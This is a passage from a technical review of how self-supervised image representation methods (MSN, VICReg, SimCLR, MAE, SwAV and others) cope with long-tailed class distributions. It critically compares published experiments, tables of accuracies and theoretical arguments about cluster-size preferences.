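where p and p⁺ are the soft cluster memberships of two views of an image, and p̄ is the average membership over the batch. The first term is the cross-entropy between the views' memberships and rewards agreement. The second rewards an even spread over the clusters. *Masked Siamese Networks for Label-Efficient Learning* (2022), which introduced MSN, includes this term to make the model use all its prototypes. With two clusters, a split of 95% to 5% scores 0.49λ worse on it than an even one.

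MSN matches k-means only if the assignments are sharp, the feature vectors and centres have length 1, and the clusters are round with equal spread. Even then, it matches a variant of k-means that measures distance by cross-entropy.

The case for VICReg is weaker. Its loss doesn't use clusters, but it pulls pairs of views together, which resembles the pairwise form of k-means. Assran and colleagues merge the variance and covariance terms into one penalty on any difference between the features' covariance matrix and the identity matrix. They show that if agreement between views has a much larger weight than this penalty, the loss becomes the k-means objective plus a term that keeps the cluster centres at right angles. Their own experiments met this condition only in part, because the variance term had the same weight as the agreement term (25) and only the covariance term had a small weight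 (1).

This version of k-means also may not favour classes of equal size. Each pair in the proof consists of views of the same photograph, and the number of clusters is the smaller of the number of photographs and the number of features. With 1,024 photographs in a batch and 8,192 features, each photograph can be its own cluster. These clusters are equal in size because every photograph has the same number of views, regardless of how many owls or pigeons the batch contains.

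VICReg's safeguards also allow groups of unequal size. A feature that equals 4.4 on a class with 5% of the images and −0.23 on the rest has a mean of zero and a variance of 1, which satisfies the variance term.

Assran and colleagues argue the SimCLR case indirectly, relying on an earlier proof that SimCLR's loss is equivalent to VICReg's under additional conditions, so any weakness in their argument for VICReg also applies to SimCLR. Their propositions do not cover masked reconstruction or methods such as BYOL that avoid collapse through network design.

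### Batches with only a few classes

Assran and colleagues then tested whether these methods depend on seeing many classes in each batch. They pretrained five methods on ImageNet, each in two ways. In one version, every batch contained equal numbers of images from 960 of the 1,000 classes. In the other, a batch of the same total size contained only 8 classes for SimCLR and 2 for the other methods. A linear probe then measured ImageNet accuracy (small mismatches in the table are due to rounding):

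| Method | 960 classes per batch | 8 or 2 classes per batch | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 66.9% | 55.8% | 11.2 |
| MSN | 77.1% | 59.4% | 17.7 |
| VICReg | 69.1% | 51.4% | 17.7 |
| data2vec | 41.5% | 40.6% | 0.8 |
| MAE | 65.9% | 65.8% | 0.1 |

The drops were even larger when the probe had only 1% of the labels, reaching 38.2 points for MSN and 30.5 for VICReg. MAE reconstructs each image separately, so its loss does not depend on the rest of the batch. Data2vec predicts a teacher network's features for the hidden parts of an image, and its loss also has no term computed over the batch.

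The few-class batches mainly damaged information about what an image shows. With these batches, SimCLR, MSN and VICReg became 0.7 to 1.9 points more accurate at estimating distances in computer-generated scenes. Assran and colleagues used an image generator to visualise MSN's prototypes, which tended to correspond to particular classes after training with many classes per batch, and to shapes, poses or textures after training with few.

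A rule that spreads images evenly across clusters would produce this result. MSN had 1,024 prototypes, and a feature that only separates dogs from buses does little to spread a batch of 512 dogs and 512 buses across all of them. Features that vary among the dogs spread the batch much better. SimCLR has a similar problem, because when a batch contains 8 classes, about one in eight of the image pairs it pushes apart belong to the same class.

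However, the experiment tested the effect of batch statistics, not of a long tail. The dataset stayed balanced, and every image had the same overall chance of appearing in a batch under both schemes. The classes within a few-class batch were also equally common. A random batch of 1,024 images from ImageNet-LT would be far more varied than a few-class batch, with only about 10 images from the largest class. The few-class batches are more like random batches of screening data in which 99% of patients are healthy, where almost every image would come from one class.

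The methods also differed in more than their objectives. MAE and data2vec trained for 800 epochs (passes through the data) and the others for 300, and the networks differed in design and size. The paper also reports MSN's classes per batch inconsistently, as 2 and 960 in the main text but 10 and 100 in an appendix. These problems are unlikely to explain drops of 11 to 18 points, because each drop is measured between two runs of the same method. But a small drop did not always mean good features. With only a few classes per batch, MSN was still almost 19 points more accurate than data2vec, although MAE was more accurate than either.

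### Training with a different size preference

A more direct test is to change the cluster sizes that the loss encourages. Assran and colleagues did this with PMSN, a version of MSN that replaces the entropy term with a penalty on the difference between the average membership p̄ and any chosen set of cluster sizes. When the chosen sizes are equal, PMSN is equivalent to MSN.

They first pasted a handwritten digit into the corner of each CIFAR-10 image, with the most common digit appearing about three times as often as the rarest. After training with a preference for equal-sized clusters, an image's nearest neighbours in feature space had different digits, so the network had discarded information about the digit. When the preferred cluster sizes matched the digit frequencies, the neighbours had the same digit.

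This demonstration used an unusually strong penalty, with a weight of 100. Sorting the images by digit would have added about 7 to the loss, while failing completely to predict which of the ten clusters an image belonged to would have added only about 2.3. At a weight of 1, which Assran and colleagues used for MSN on ImageNet, sorting by digit would have added about 0.07. The demonstration shows that a preference for equal sizes can suppress an unevenly distributed feature, but it exaggerates how strong that preference usually is.

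On naturally skewed photographs the effect was much smaller. Assran and colleagues pretrained PMSN on iNaturalist 2018 with 8,142 prototypes, one per species, and tested it with linear probes:

| Preferred cluster sizes | iNaturalist 2018 | CIFAR-100 | Places205 (scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 29.1% | 59.4% | 36.9% |
| Power law | 30.1% | 60.1% | 37.7% |
| True species frequencies | 32.1% | 60.3% | 38.3% |

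The power law made the size of the kth-largest cluster proportional to 1/k^0.25. Unlike the true frequencies, it requires no labels, but it recovered only a third of the three-point gain on iNaturalist.

Those three points are also only about a quarter of what MSN lost in the comparison by Balestriero and colleagues when pretraining moved from ImageNet to iNaturalist. The rest of that loss may be unrelated to preferred cluster sizes.

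For models trained on ImageNet, whose classes are nearly equal in size, the power law lowered transfer accuracy on iNaturalist from 41.9% to 22.0% and accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 81.7% to 63.8%. Assran and colleagues conclude that the preferred cluster sizes should match the class frequencies.

The sizes of the effects don't fit that explanation well. On iNaturalist, the most common species has 500 times as many images as the rarest, and preferring equal clusters lowered performance by three points. On ImageNet, the power law made the largest cluster at most about ten times the size of the smallest, and this much milder mismatch lowered performance by almost twenty points. The two experiments used networks of different sizes, but that seems unlikely to explain why the milder mismatch did more harm. The power-law preference may have caused another problem in training.

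Assran and colleagues tried making the batches more balanced by sampling rare species in iNaturalist more often, so that a species with 100 times as many photographs as another appeared only 10 times as often. Accuracy fell from 29.1% to 23.4%, although balancing should also have helped if the mismatch between equal clusters and unequal classes were the main problem. They suggest that repeating the same few photographs of rare species reduced the variety of images the network saw, which could have outweighed any benefit from balance.

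### Whether the two readings conflict

The mathematical results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. HaoChen and colleagues assume more features than groups, so a rare group can keep its own feature. The k-means argument applies when clusters are scarce, and in the worked example, adding a third cluster was enough to keep the rare class separate. Even if all K clusters must be the same size, a class can fill one by itself if it makes up at least 1/K of the data.

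Asano and colleagues found little harm from their equal-size rule, probably because their clusters were smaller than even the smallest class. They tested the rule on CIFAR-10 after removing 10% of one class, 20% of the next and so on. If one class kept all its images, the smallest had 500 out of 27,500 (r = 0.1). They used 128 clusters of about 215 images each, so the smallest class could fill two. Linear-probe accuracy fell from 79.8% to 77.2% with the equal-size rule, from 77.5% to 75.2% with k-means labels and from 90.2% to 86.8% with supervised training.

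Asano and colleagues concluded that their method does not need balanced classes, which holds for this mild skew. They also concluded that SSL was more robust than supervised training, but that depends on the test. In a nearest-neighbour test, their method lost 7.3% of its accuracy, while supervised training lost only 5.9%. The skewed dataset was also little more than half the size of the original, so some of each loss may come from having fewer images.

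Extra clusters help SwAV less, because it applies its equal-size rule to each batch separately. A species with 10 photographs among iNaturalist's 430,000 would be absent from about 91% of random batches of 4,096. If a prototype represented this species, SwAV would have to assign images of other species to it in those batches.

Caron and colleagues pretrained SwAV on a billion random Instagram images. A linear probe on ImageNet reached 66.5%, compared with 60.4% for SimCLR. They took this as evidence that SwAV's advantage does not depend on the data distribution. But the comparison does not show how much the equal-size rule hurts SwAV, because there was no balanced set of Instagram images and SimCLR may also tend toward equal-sized clusters.

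VICReg's results are the clearest sign that dependence on varied batches and weakness on long-tailed data are different problems. VICReg was among the methods hurt most by batches containing few classes, but its performance dropped far less than that of SimCLR or MSN when Balestriero and colleagues switched pretraining to iNaturalist. This fits the observation that VICReg's loss can accommodate groups of unequal size.

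*Why Prototypes Collapse* (Arteaga, Aasan et al., 2025) suggests that a method can end up with far fewer distinct clusters than it nominally has. After training, only 908 of DINO's 60,000 prototypes remained distinct, because the rest had become near-copies of one another. CARP, a related method that divides its prototypes into random subsets during training, kept 7,052 of 65,536.

Arteaga and colleagues then pretrained both methods on iNaturalist 2018 with two remedies. One adds a penalty that pushes prototypes apart. The other fits the prototypes separately from the encoder, as the centres of a Gaussian mixture.

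| Method | Species with over 100 images | Species with 20 or fewer | All species |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 55.2% | 41.9% | 45.3% |
| DINO, prototypes pushed apart | 59.8% | 45.0% | 49.0% |
| DINO, prototypes fitted separately | 44.9% | 33.1% | 36.2% |
| CARP | 56.0% | 42.5% | 45.9% |
| CARP, prototypes pushed apart | 55.5% | 41.8% | 45.3% |
| CARP, prototypes fitted separately | 59.1% | 45.9% | 48.9% |

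Each remedy helped one method and hurt the other. Arteaga and colleagues attribute the failures to settings they had not tuned for this data. Where a remedy worked, rare species gained 3.1 to 3.4 points and common ones gained 3.1 to 4.6, so it helped rare species but did not favour them. Separate fitting barely changed CARP's results on ImageNet, which suggests that distinct prototypes matter more on iNaturalist. The reason could be iNaturalist's thousands of similar species rather than its skew.

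The experiment did not vary the preferred cluster sizes. Duplicate prototypes can let a method represent groups of unequal size even under an equal-size rule. If 19 of 20 prototypes were identical, each of the 20 could receive 5% of the images while the actual groups held 95% and 5%. Removing duplicates gives rare classes more clusters to occupy, but it may also make unequal groups harder to represent.

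## Controlled experiments on natural images

The mathematical arguments about self-supervised features lead to different conclusions, and none of them predicts how much accuracy models lose on real photographs when the training data is long-tailed. Liu and colleagues measured this loss by pretraining networks on balanced and long-tailed datasets of equal size, with and without labels. Self-supervised learning lost less accuracy than supervised learning in every configuration they tried. But on ImageNet-LT, their main dataset, both methods lost only a few points, and supervised learning was usually still better at recognising the classes in the pretraining data.

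### Balanced and skewed datasets of the same size

ImageNet-LT has 116,000 images, with five in its rarest class (r = 0.004). Liu and colleagues also built a more imbalanced version with 80,000 images and three in the rarest class (r = 0.0025). They cut each dataset to 75%, 50%, 25% and 12.5% of its size and sampled balanced datasets of the same sizes. In the smallest version of ImageNet-LT, a class of five images would be left with fewer than one on average, so some classes were probably missing from the pretraining data.

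They trained a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on each dataset. SL used ordinary cross-entropy with no correction for class imbalance, and SSL used SimSiam or MoCo v2. They then discarded the supervised network's final layer so that both kinds of pretraining left only an encoder.

For the in-domain test, they trained a linear probe on the full ImageNet dataset of 1.28 million labelled images. For the out-of-domain test, they fine-tuned each network on four smaller datasets, covering bird species, car models, aircraft and pet breeds, and averaged the results.

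### Accuracy on the pretraining classes

The in-domain results for r = 0.004 were as follows, with accuracy after balanced pretraining first and after skewed pretraining second:

| Pretraining images | MoCo v2 | Relative gap | SL | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116,000 | 50.4% → 49.5% | 1.8% | 54.3% → 52.9% | 2.6% |
| 87,000 | 43.5% → 43.2% | 0.7% | 51.6% → 49.6% | 3.9% |
| 58,000 | 40.9% → 39.5% | 3.4% | 46.1% → 44.0% | 4.6% |
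| 29,000 | 37.0% → 36.6% | 1.1% | 40.5% → 37.3% | 7.9% |
| 14,000 | 30.8% → 30.5% | 1.0% | 26.3% → 24.9% | 5.3% |

The relative gap averages 1.6% for MoCo v2 and 4.8% for SL. No single row is very convincing. On the full ImageNet-LT, MoCo v2 lost 0.9 points and SL lost 1.4, and Liu and colleagues did not have the computing resources to estimate the random variation in this test. MoCo v2's relative gap also varies between 0.7% and 3.4% with no obvious trend, which suggests that chance moves these figures by a point or so. SSL lost less than SL at all five sizes, which is better evidence than any one row.

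SL was nevertheless more accurate than MoCo v2 at the four larger sizes, and MoCo v2 was ahead only with 14,000 images. At those four sizes, SL was more accurate even when it was pretrained on skewed data and MoCo v2 on balanced data (52.9% against 50.4% with 116,000 images). Someone who had the labels and wanted to recognise these 1,000 classes would therefore have done better with SL at those sizes, even though it was less robust.

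The number of images mattered far more than their distribution. Halving the balanced dataset from 116,000 images to 58,000 lowered MoCo v2's score by 9.5 points and SL's by 8.2.

### Accuracy on other tasks

After fine-tuning on the four other datasets, the skew in pretraining had almost no effect on the SSL networks:

| Pretraining images | MoCo v2 | SimSiam | SL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116,000 | 80.3% → 80.2% | 80.7% → 80.6% | 76.6% → 75.5% |
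| 87,000 | 79.8% → 80.1% | 80.4% → 79.9% | 74.7% → 73.3% |
| 58,000 | 79.7% → 79.5% | 79.9% → 79.6% | 71.9% → 70.4% |
| 29,000 | 77.4% → 77.8% | 78.7% → 78.8% | 67.4% → 65.8% |
| 14,000 | 77.0% → 77.3% | 77.2% → 76.9% | 59.1% → 57.8% |

MoCo v2 did slightly better after skewed pretraining at three of the five sizes. Elsewhere in the paper, Liu and colleagues reverse its full-size accuracies, giving 80.3% after skewed pretraining and 80.2% after balanced. The discrepancy is harmless, since the four datasets average 80.3% in both cases. SL lost 1.1 to 1.6 points at every size, a relative gap of 1.4% to 2.4%. Here SSL was also more accurate than SL throughout.

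However, the SSL networks' accuracy on these tasks hardly depended on the pretraining data. Cutting the balanced dataset from 116,000 images to 14,000 lowered SimSiam's accuracy by 3.5 points and SL's by 17.5. A method that loses so little accuracy without seven-eighths of its data will also lose little when the class frequencies change. One way to allow for this is to divide the average loss from skew by the loss from that cut in data. The results are close, at about 6% for SimSiam and 8% for SL. (MoCo v2 had no average loss to divide.) The same calculation for the in-domain test gives 3% for MoCo v2 and 7% for SL, so low sensitivity to the pretraining data is a less convincing explanation for the advantage there.

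Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks on Pascal VOC, a benchmark for locating objects in photographs. Pretraining on imbalanced data lowered the detection score by 0.2 to 0.5 points for MoCo v2 and by 0.5 to 2.2 points for supervised learning.

### Steeper skew, and the results on CIFAR-10

Imbalance reduced SSL's accuracy on the steeper version of ImageNet-LT. Liu and colleagues plot the relative gaps but don't list the balanced accuracies, so the following figures are rough estimates based on interpolating between the balanced results above. For datasets of 20,000 to 80,000 images, the in-domain gap is about 4% to 8% for MoCo v2 and 8% to 15% for SL. After transfer to other tasks, it is about 1% to 2% for MoCo v2 and 3% to 5% for SL.

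MoCo v2's in-domain loss was several times larger than at r = 0.004, although the rarest class had shrunk only from five images to three. The imbalance ratio doesn't capture much of the change because it compares only the rarest and most common classes, and the other 998 classes had also become scarcer relative to the most common one.

For CIFAR-10, the researchers used a smaller network, ResNet-18, and compared SimSiam with SL at r = 0.1 and r = 0.01. SL again had the larger gap throughout. Their out-of-domain test was mild, because it used a linear probe on STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10.

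They give exact figures for SimSiam in two in-domain cases. When class sizes decreased gradually from 5,000 images to 50 (r = 0.01), accuracy was 81.4%, compared with 82.0% for a balanced dataset of the same size. When five classes were common and five were rare, it was 84.3%, compared with 85.8%. They label the second case r = 0.02, although they describe 5,000 images in each common class and 50 in each rare class, which implies 0.01. The relative gap is 0.7% in the first case, about the size of the spread between repeated tests, and 1.7% in the second, well outside that spread.

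In the second case, they also compared SimSiam's loss on its training images with its loss on new images. The difference was 0.035 for the common classes and 0.081 for the rare ones. After balanced pretraining, it was about 0.037 for both. SSL therefore overfitted the rare images even though it used no labels, which led them to design a reweighted penalty for such images.

### Losses that the average and the probe can hide

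Liu and colleagues report average accuracy over all classes, which can hide large losses on rare ones. A balanced dataset of 116,000 images has about 116 per class, while ImageNet-LT has 1,280 in its most common class and 5 in its rarest, so switching to skewed data also gives some classes many more images. If 300 common classes gained five points each, 300 rare classes lost eight, and the other 400 stayed the same, average accuracy would fall by 0.9 points, the same as MoCo v2's loss. The published averages cannot rule out such a pattern for either SSL or SL.

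The balanced probe is trained on about 1,280 labelled images per class, including the classes that had only five images in pretraining. This is the right way to test whether the features still contain the information that identifies a rare class, but it doesn't test whether a classifier can learn that class from a few labels. Someone with five photographs of a rare owl usually has to train the final classifier on five labels or fewer. Five examples may be too few to find the boundary, even if the features separate the owl well.

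Skewed labels also bias the final classifier. In *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Kang, Xie and colleagues (2020) adjusted only that classifier after ordinary training and outperformed specially designed losses and sampling schemes on ImageNet-LT and iNaturalist. A balanced probe similarly corrects the classifier, but with far more labels, so a user with skewed labels would not get the accuracies above.

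### Are contrastive features balanced?

In *Exploring Balanced Feature Spaces for Representation Learning*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2021) had already compared contrastive SSL with supervised learning on several datasets whose class frequencies ranged from balanced to long-tailed. Supervised accuracy dropped sharply as the skew increased, while contrastive methods remained stable even under heavy imbalance. They concluded that contrastive learning produces a balanced feature space, where a linear classifier can separate every class about equally well.

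That is a stronger claim than saying the relative gap is small, because it concerns differences between classes and not just the average. It would rule out gains on common classes hiding losses on rare ones. It also goes further than the results on ImageNet-LT, which is more steeply imbalanced and on which MoCo v2 lost noticeable accuracy.

*Combating Representation Learning Disparity with Geometric Harmonization* (2023) argues nearly the opposite. Contrastive losses spread individual images evenly through the feature space, so each class occupies a region in proportion to its number of images. With 900 images of pigeons, 90 of gulls and 10 of owls, the pigeons would take up about 90% of the space and the owls 1%. This problem doesn't arise on balanced data, because spreading the images evenly also gives each class an equal share.

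Both descriptions can be true. A class in a small region can be as easy to separate as one in a large region if no other class lies there and the probe has plenty of labels. A small region is more of a handicap when labels are scarce, because a slightly misplaced boundary can cut off much of the class. So features that appear balanced when the probe is trained on 1,280 labels per class may appear less balanced when it is trained on five.

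Kang and colleagues later developed k-positive contrastive learning, which combines contrastive training with class labels, and reported the best results at the time on long-tailed benchmarks. But a contrastive loss does not by itself protect against imbalance. Mildenberger, Hager and colleagues (2025) found that supervised contrastive learning, which uses labels to decide which images should have similar features, performed worse on seven two-class datasets of natural and medical images as the imbalance grew. If SSL is robust, the reason is more likely the absence of labels than the contrastive loss.

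### Self-supervised pretraining before training on skewed labels

Most people with a long-tailed labelled dataset have no balanced labels for a probe, so they need to know whether to pretrain with SSL before training on the labels they have. Yang and Xu tested this on long-tailed versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, on ImageNet-LT and on iNaturalist 2018. They pretrained each SSL network on the skewed training images without labels, then trained it normally on the same images with their labels and tested it on balanced data. The SSL networks therefore had no extra images.

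On ImageNet-LT and iNaturalist they pretrained a ResNet-50 with MoCo. In the table, their error rates are converted to accuracy, without pretraining first and with it second:

| Training on the labels | ImageNet-LT | iNaturalist 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 38.4% → 45.6% | 60.7% → 64.4% |
| Class-balanced cross-entropy | 40.3% → 47.6% | 63.5% → 65.9% |
| Encoder trained first, final layer retrained | 47.3% → 51.3% | 65.2% → 68.1% |

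Pretraining helped in every case, but with ResNet-10, a much smaller network, the gains on ImageNet-LT were only 1.1 to 2.1 points, so the benefit depended heavily on network size.

The gain in accuracy also depended on the SSL method. On the CIFAR datasets, Yang and Xu mainly used rotation prediction, in which the network learns to tell whether an image has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. On CIFAR-10 with r = 0.02, rotation prediction raised accuracy by 3.4 points and MoCo by only 1.0. On ImageNet-LT, MoCo did better, raising accuracy by 7.2 points compared with 5.9 for rotation prediction. They suggest that MoCo needs more images to compare than small, skewed datasets contain.

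Yang and Xu found gains across common and rare classes, most clearly on the rare ones. This conflicts with the 2021 survey by Zhang, Kang and colleagues, in which SSL pretraining followed by class-balanced resampling reduced rare-class accuracy by almost twelve points. The survey did find rare-class gains with its other three methods, so resampling, which tends to overfit rare classes, may be a special case.

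### How much of the gain comes from the skew?

Yang and Xu conclude that pretraining helps more as the labels become more skewed. With class-balanced cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, the gain was 1.7 points at r = 0.1 and 4.2 points at r = 0.01. But the model without pretraining also made more errors at r = 0.01, and pretraining removed a similar share of the errors in both cases, 13% at r = 0.1 and 15% at r = 0.01. On CIFAR-100, however, that share grew from 2% to 7%.

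Even that growth might come entirely from having fewer labeled images. The researchers made the CIFAR datasets more skewed by removing images, so CIFAR-10 had 20,431 images at r = 0.1 and 12,406 at r = 0.01. Pretraining generally helps more when labels are scarce, whatever their distribution. The published comparison doesn't include a run on 12,406 balanced images, which would be needed to separate the effect of skew from that of dataset size.

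The pretrained networks also trained for longer, because they had SSL in addition to the same number of supervised epochs. Some of the supervised baselines were weak. In Yang and Xu's experiments, a ResNet-50 reached 38.4% accuracy on ImageNet-LT with ordinary training and 45.6% with SSL pretraining. Liu and colleagues reached 49.3% with ordinary training of the same architecture.

The gain shrinks against better baselines without disappearing. Three groups tested SSL pretraining on ImageNet-LT with a method that trains the encoder first and then refits the final layer:

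| Source | Without SSL pretraining | With SSL pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and Xu | 47.3% | 51.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | 52.0% | 55.0% |
| The 2021 survey by Zhang, Kang and colleagues | 50.3% | 53.3% |

A gain of three or four points looks reproducible. Some of the gain in the second row may come from RandAugment, a set of strong random image alterations that Liu and colleagues used when fine-tuning the pretrained network. Their result was close to that of RIDE, an ensemble designed for long-tailed data, which scored 54.9% with the same size of network.

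SSL pretraining and methods designed for imbalanced labels seem to fix some of the same problems. Yang and Xu also tested pretraining on a version of CIFAR-10 in which half the classes were common and half were rare (r = 0.01). With ordinary cross-entropy, pretraining raised accuracy from 63.3% to 72.7%. With LDAM-DRW, which requires the network to separate rare classes by a wider margin and reweights the loss late in training, it raised accuracy from 76.9% to 77.0%. On this dataset, pretraining added almost nothing to LDAM-DRW, and LDAM-DRW without pretraining was more accurate than cross-entropy with it.

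### Extra unlabelled images

Hospitals and wildlife surveys often have many more images than labels. Yang and Xu studied this situation in a separate experiment using pseudo-labelling, in which a classifier trained on the labelled images guesses labels for the others and a new classifier trains on both. This isn't SSL in the sense used here, because the guesses depend on people's labels. But the experiment isolates the effect of skew in the unlabelled data well, because it changed the class frequencies of the unlabelled images while keeping their number the same.

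With CIFAR-10 at r = 0.01 as the labelled data, ordinary training reached 70.4% accuracy. Adding five times as many unlabelled images raised accuracy to 82.5% when they were balanced, 81.3% when they were as skewed as the labelled images, and 79.9% when twice as skewed. Skew therefore removed at most about a fifth of the gain.

Irrelevant images were more harmful. In a related test with r = 0.02, the unlabelled data helped only if at least about 60% of it came from the ten classes, and below that it could reduce accuracy. Large unlabelled collections tend to be skewed and contain many irrelevant images, so removing those images may be a higher priority than balancing the classes.

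### Masked reconstruction and caption-trained models

The networks in these studies are small by current standards, and most of the SSL methods compare views of images. *Learning Imbalanced Data With Vision Transformers* (Xu, 2023) extended the evidence to masked reconstruction and vision Transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Xu trained these Transformers from scratch on ImageNet-LT and found that masked pretraining was robust to the long tail. This fits the earlier finding that MAE was hardly affected when each batch contained only a few classes. The full training method also includes a loss corrected for class frequency, so its final accuracy does not measure the effect of masked pretraining alone.

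Many large vision models learn from captioned images instead of images alone. The best known, CLIP, trains an image encoder and a text encoder to match photographs with their captions. In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that CLIP was notably more robust than supervised learning to the severe imbalance in web data. They attribute this partly to the training task, which works like a classification problem whose set of classes keeps changing.

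CLIP's robustness is not evidence that learning without labels protects rare classes, because captions supply much of the information that labels would. The caption "barn owl on a fence post" names the species, and so distinguishes the barn owl from other owls, which the label "bird" would not. Caption training may therefore be robust because its supervision is richer, whereas SSL is supposed to be robust because it has no supervision to bias it.

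When a caption-trained model is adapted to a small long-tailed dataset, its accuracy on rare classes is hard to interpret because those classes may be common in its pretraining data. A class with five images in ImageNet-LT, for example, may have thousands of captioned photographs on the web. Recognising that class well would be useful in practice, but it would be weak evidence that the model can learn from rare data. Testing that ability requires an estimate of how often each class occurred in the pretraining data, as well as separate accuracies for the rare classes after adaptation.

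### A misplaced citation for robustness to Zipfian data

Chan and colleagues cite two papers as empirical evidence that SSL makes supervised learners more robust to imbalance. One is the study by Liu and colleagues. The other, which they cite for Zipfian or long-tailed inputs in particular, is *Self-Supervised Aggregation of Diverse Experts for Test-Agnostic Long-Tailed Recognition* by Zhang, Hooi and colleagues (2021). Chan and colleagues cite it as "Zhang et al., 2021b" and list it under an earlier title. The paper introduces SADE, which learns its features from labels.

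SADE is meant for cases in which the class frequencies change after training. A driving system trained in a city, for instance, sees many pedestrians and few fallen stones, and may then have to work in the mountains. SADE trains three classifiers, called experts, on top of a shared encoder. Each uses labels and a different loss, so that one is best on common classes, one on balanced data and one on rare classes. The combined prediction is

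softmax(w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃)

where v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the experts' class scores and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1.

SADE uses self-supervision only after training, to choose the weights of its three experts. It makes two altered copies of each unlabelled test image and picks the weights that make the predictions for the two copies agree most closely. This works because an expert's predictions are more consistent on the classes it classifies best. For rare classes in ImageNet-LT, the similarity between the two predictions was 0.58 for the rare-class expert and 0.43 for the common-class expert.

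In SADE, the encoder and all three experts learn from labels, and self-supervision sets only the three weights used to combine the experts' predictions. SADE's accuracy of 58.8% on ImageNet-LT is therefore good evidence for combining specialised classifiers, but not for the robustness of self-supervised features. The survey experiment is a more relevant test because it gave SADE a self-supervised starting point, which raised its overall accuracy by 0.8 points. Chan and colleagues' claim therefore depends on the first citation.

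### From artificial tails to natural ones

Researchers make an artificial tail by deleting images from some classes of a balanced dataset. This assumes, as Liu and colleagues state, that images of a class have the same distribution whether the class is common or rare. If five owl photographs remain, they are a random sample from a large and varied collection. In a natural dataset, all five might come from one photographer on one evening, and an encoder could group them by their background. Of the datasets above, only iNaturalist has a natural tail. Yang and Xu used it to study pretraining before training on skewed labels, but without a balanced version for comparison.

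With only ten classes, the choice of which ones become rare can also matter a lot. Liu and colleagues reduce the CIFAR-10 classes in numerical order, so classes with higher numbers keep fewer images. In the dataset's standard order, aeroplanes would be the most common class and trucks the rarest. Cars, the second most common, look much like trucks, so their features could help a model recognise trucks. If frogs were the rarest class, no common class would resemble them as closely. Liu and colleagues use the same fixed datasets for every method, which makes the comparison between SSL and SL fair but doesn't show how much it would change if other classes were rare.

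A difference of half a point also warrants caution because of how Liu and colleagues measure spread. They repeat only the final evaluation, three times, so the spread they report does not include variation between separate pretraining runs.

The balanced datasets in these experiments are also balanced only by label. A class called "dog" can contain thousands of Labradors and only a few dogs of rare breeds, and deleting images to equalise the classes does not remove this imbalance. Chan and colleagues point out that reweighting and balanced accuracy cannot correct for skew within a class, a problem known as hidden stratification. The balanced datasets therefore still have long tails within their classes, and comparing them with more skewed datasets may understate how much a long tail harms performance.

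The experiments also tested only two SSL methods, MoCo v2 and SimSiam. Both were fairly robust, but this does not show that other methods are. Neither forces images into clusters of equal size. SwAV and MSN do, or nearly do, and MSN was one of the methods whose accuracy dropped sharply when pretraining moved from ImageNet to iNaturalist.

Finally, small experiments combine two kinds of rarity. A class with five of ImageNet-LT's 116,000 images is rare relative to the others, and it also has too few images to learn from. At the same frequency, it would have about 43,000 images in a collection of a billion, the size that Caron and colleagues used for SwAV. The main explanation for SSL's advantage assumes that neither supervised nor self-supervised learning can learn directly from so few rare images. That assumption would no longer hold for this class. The tail would instead contain much rarer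 classes, and no experiment on 116,000 images can show how either method would handle them.

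## Experiments that rebalance the loss or the data

Several groups have built corrections for skewed data that need no class labels, and most report higher accuracy with them. These corrections would gain nothing if skew did no harm to SSL, so the size of the gain roughly measures how much skew still harms ordinary SSL.

The gain from a correction is only a rough measure of the harm done by imbalance, because the correction may simply be a better way to train. Suppose a self-supervised model reaches 80% accuracy after balanced pretraining and 76% after skewed pretraining, and a correction raises the 76% to 81%. The skew lowered accuracy by four points and the correction raised it by five, so the correction probably did more than undo the harm. Applying the same correction to balanced data would show how much more, because a gain there has little to do with class frequencies.

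### How much harm there is to repair

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Damaging Contrastive Learning*, measured the harm separately for common and rare classes. They pretrained SimCLR on long-tailed and balanced datasets of the same size, then trained a linear probe on either the full balanced dataset or 1% of it. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, when pretraining switched from balanced to skewed data:

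| Pretraining data | Labels for the probe | Common classes | Medium | Rare | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, r = 0.01 | All | −4.8 | −5.3 | −6.1 | −5.3 |
| | 1% | −1.1 | −6.3 | −17.3 | −7.5 |
| CIFAR-100, r = 0.01 | All | +3.3 | +0.9 | −3.0 | +0.4 |
| | 1% | +5.2 | −3.2 | −8.0 | −1.9 |
| ImageNet-LT, 116,000 images | All | +0.5 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| | 1% | +2.1 | −0.8 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
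| Another long-tailed ImageNet, 230,000 images | All | +0.9 | −0.7 | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| | 1% | +3.7 | −3.4 | −4.2 | −0.3 |
| 100 ImageNet classes, 12,000 images | All | +0.7 | −2.6 | −2.2 | −1.3 |
| | 1% | −0.5 | −5.7 | −5.9 | −3.7 |

These figures show that averages like those Liu and colleagues published can hide large losses on rare classes. On the larger long-tailed ImageNet, average accuracy with 1% of the labels fell by only 0.3 points, while the common classes gained 3.7 and the rare ones lost 4.2. On ImageNet-LT, though, the rare classes lost at most 0.6 points, so the small average loss hid very little. The two datasets have the same imbalance ratio, about 0.004, which is another sign that the ratio captures little.

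The measured damage was much larger when labels were scarce. On CIFAR-10, the rare classes lost 6.1 points when the probe had 5,000 labels per class and 17.3 when it had about 50. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a large balanced set of labels can compensate for unbalanced features. They conclude that contrastive learning is not immune to imbalance, but they ran no supervised comparison in these tests, so the results don't show whether it is more robust than SL.

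In the CIFAR-100 row, the rarest third of the classes lost 3.0 points of accuracy with full labels. Fully restoring those classes without changing the others would raise average accuracy by about one point. Most gains reported on CIFAR-100 are several times larger.

### Flattening the loss around rare images

Liu and colleagues found that SSL overfits rare images and designed reweighted SAM to correct this. The method regularises the network more strongly on images that seem to be rare.

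Without labels, they estimate rarity from the features. They first train an encoder with ordinary SSL, then give image i the weight

w_i = [ (1/n) Σ_j K(f(x_i) − f(x_j), h) ]^(−α)

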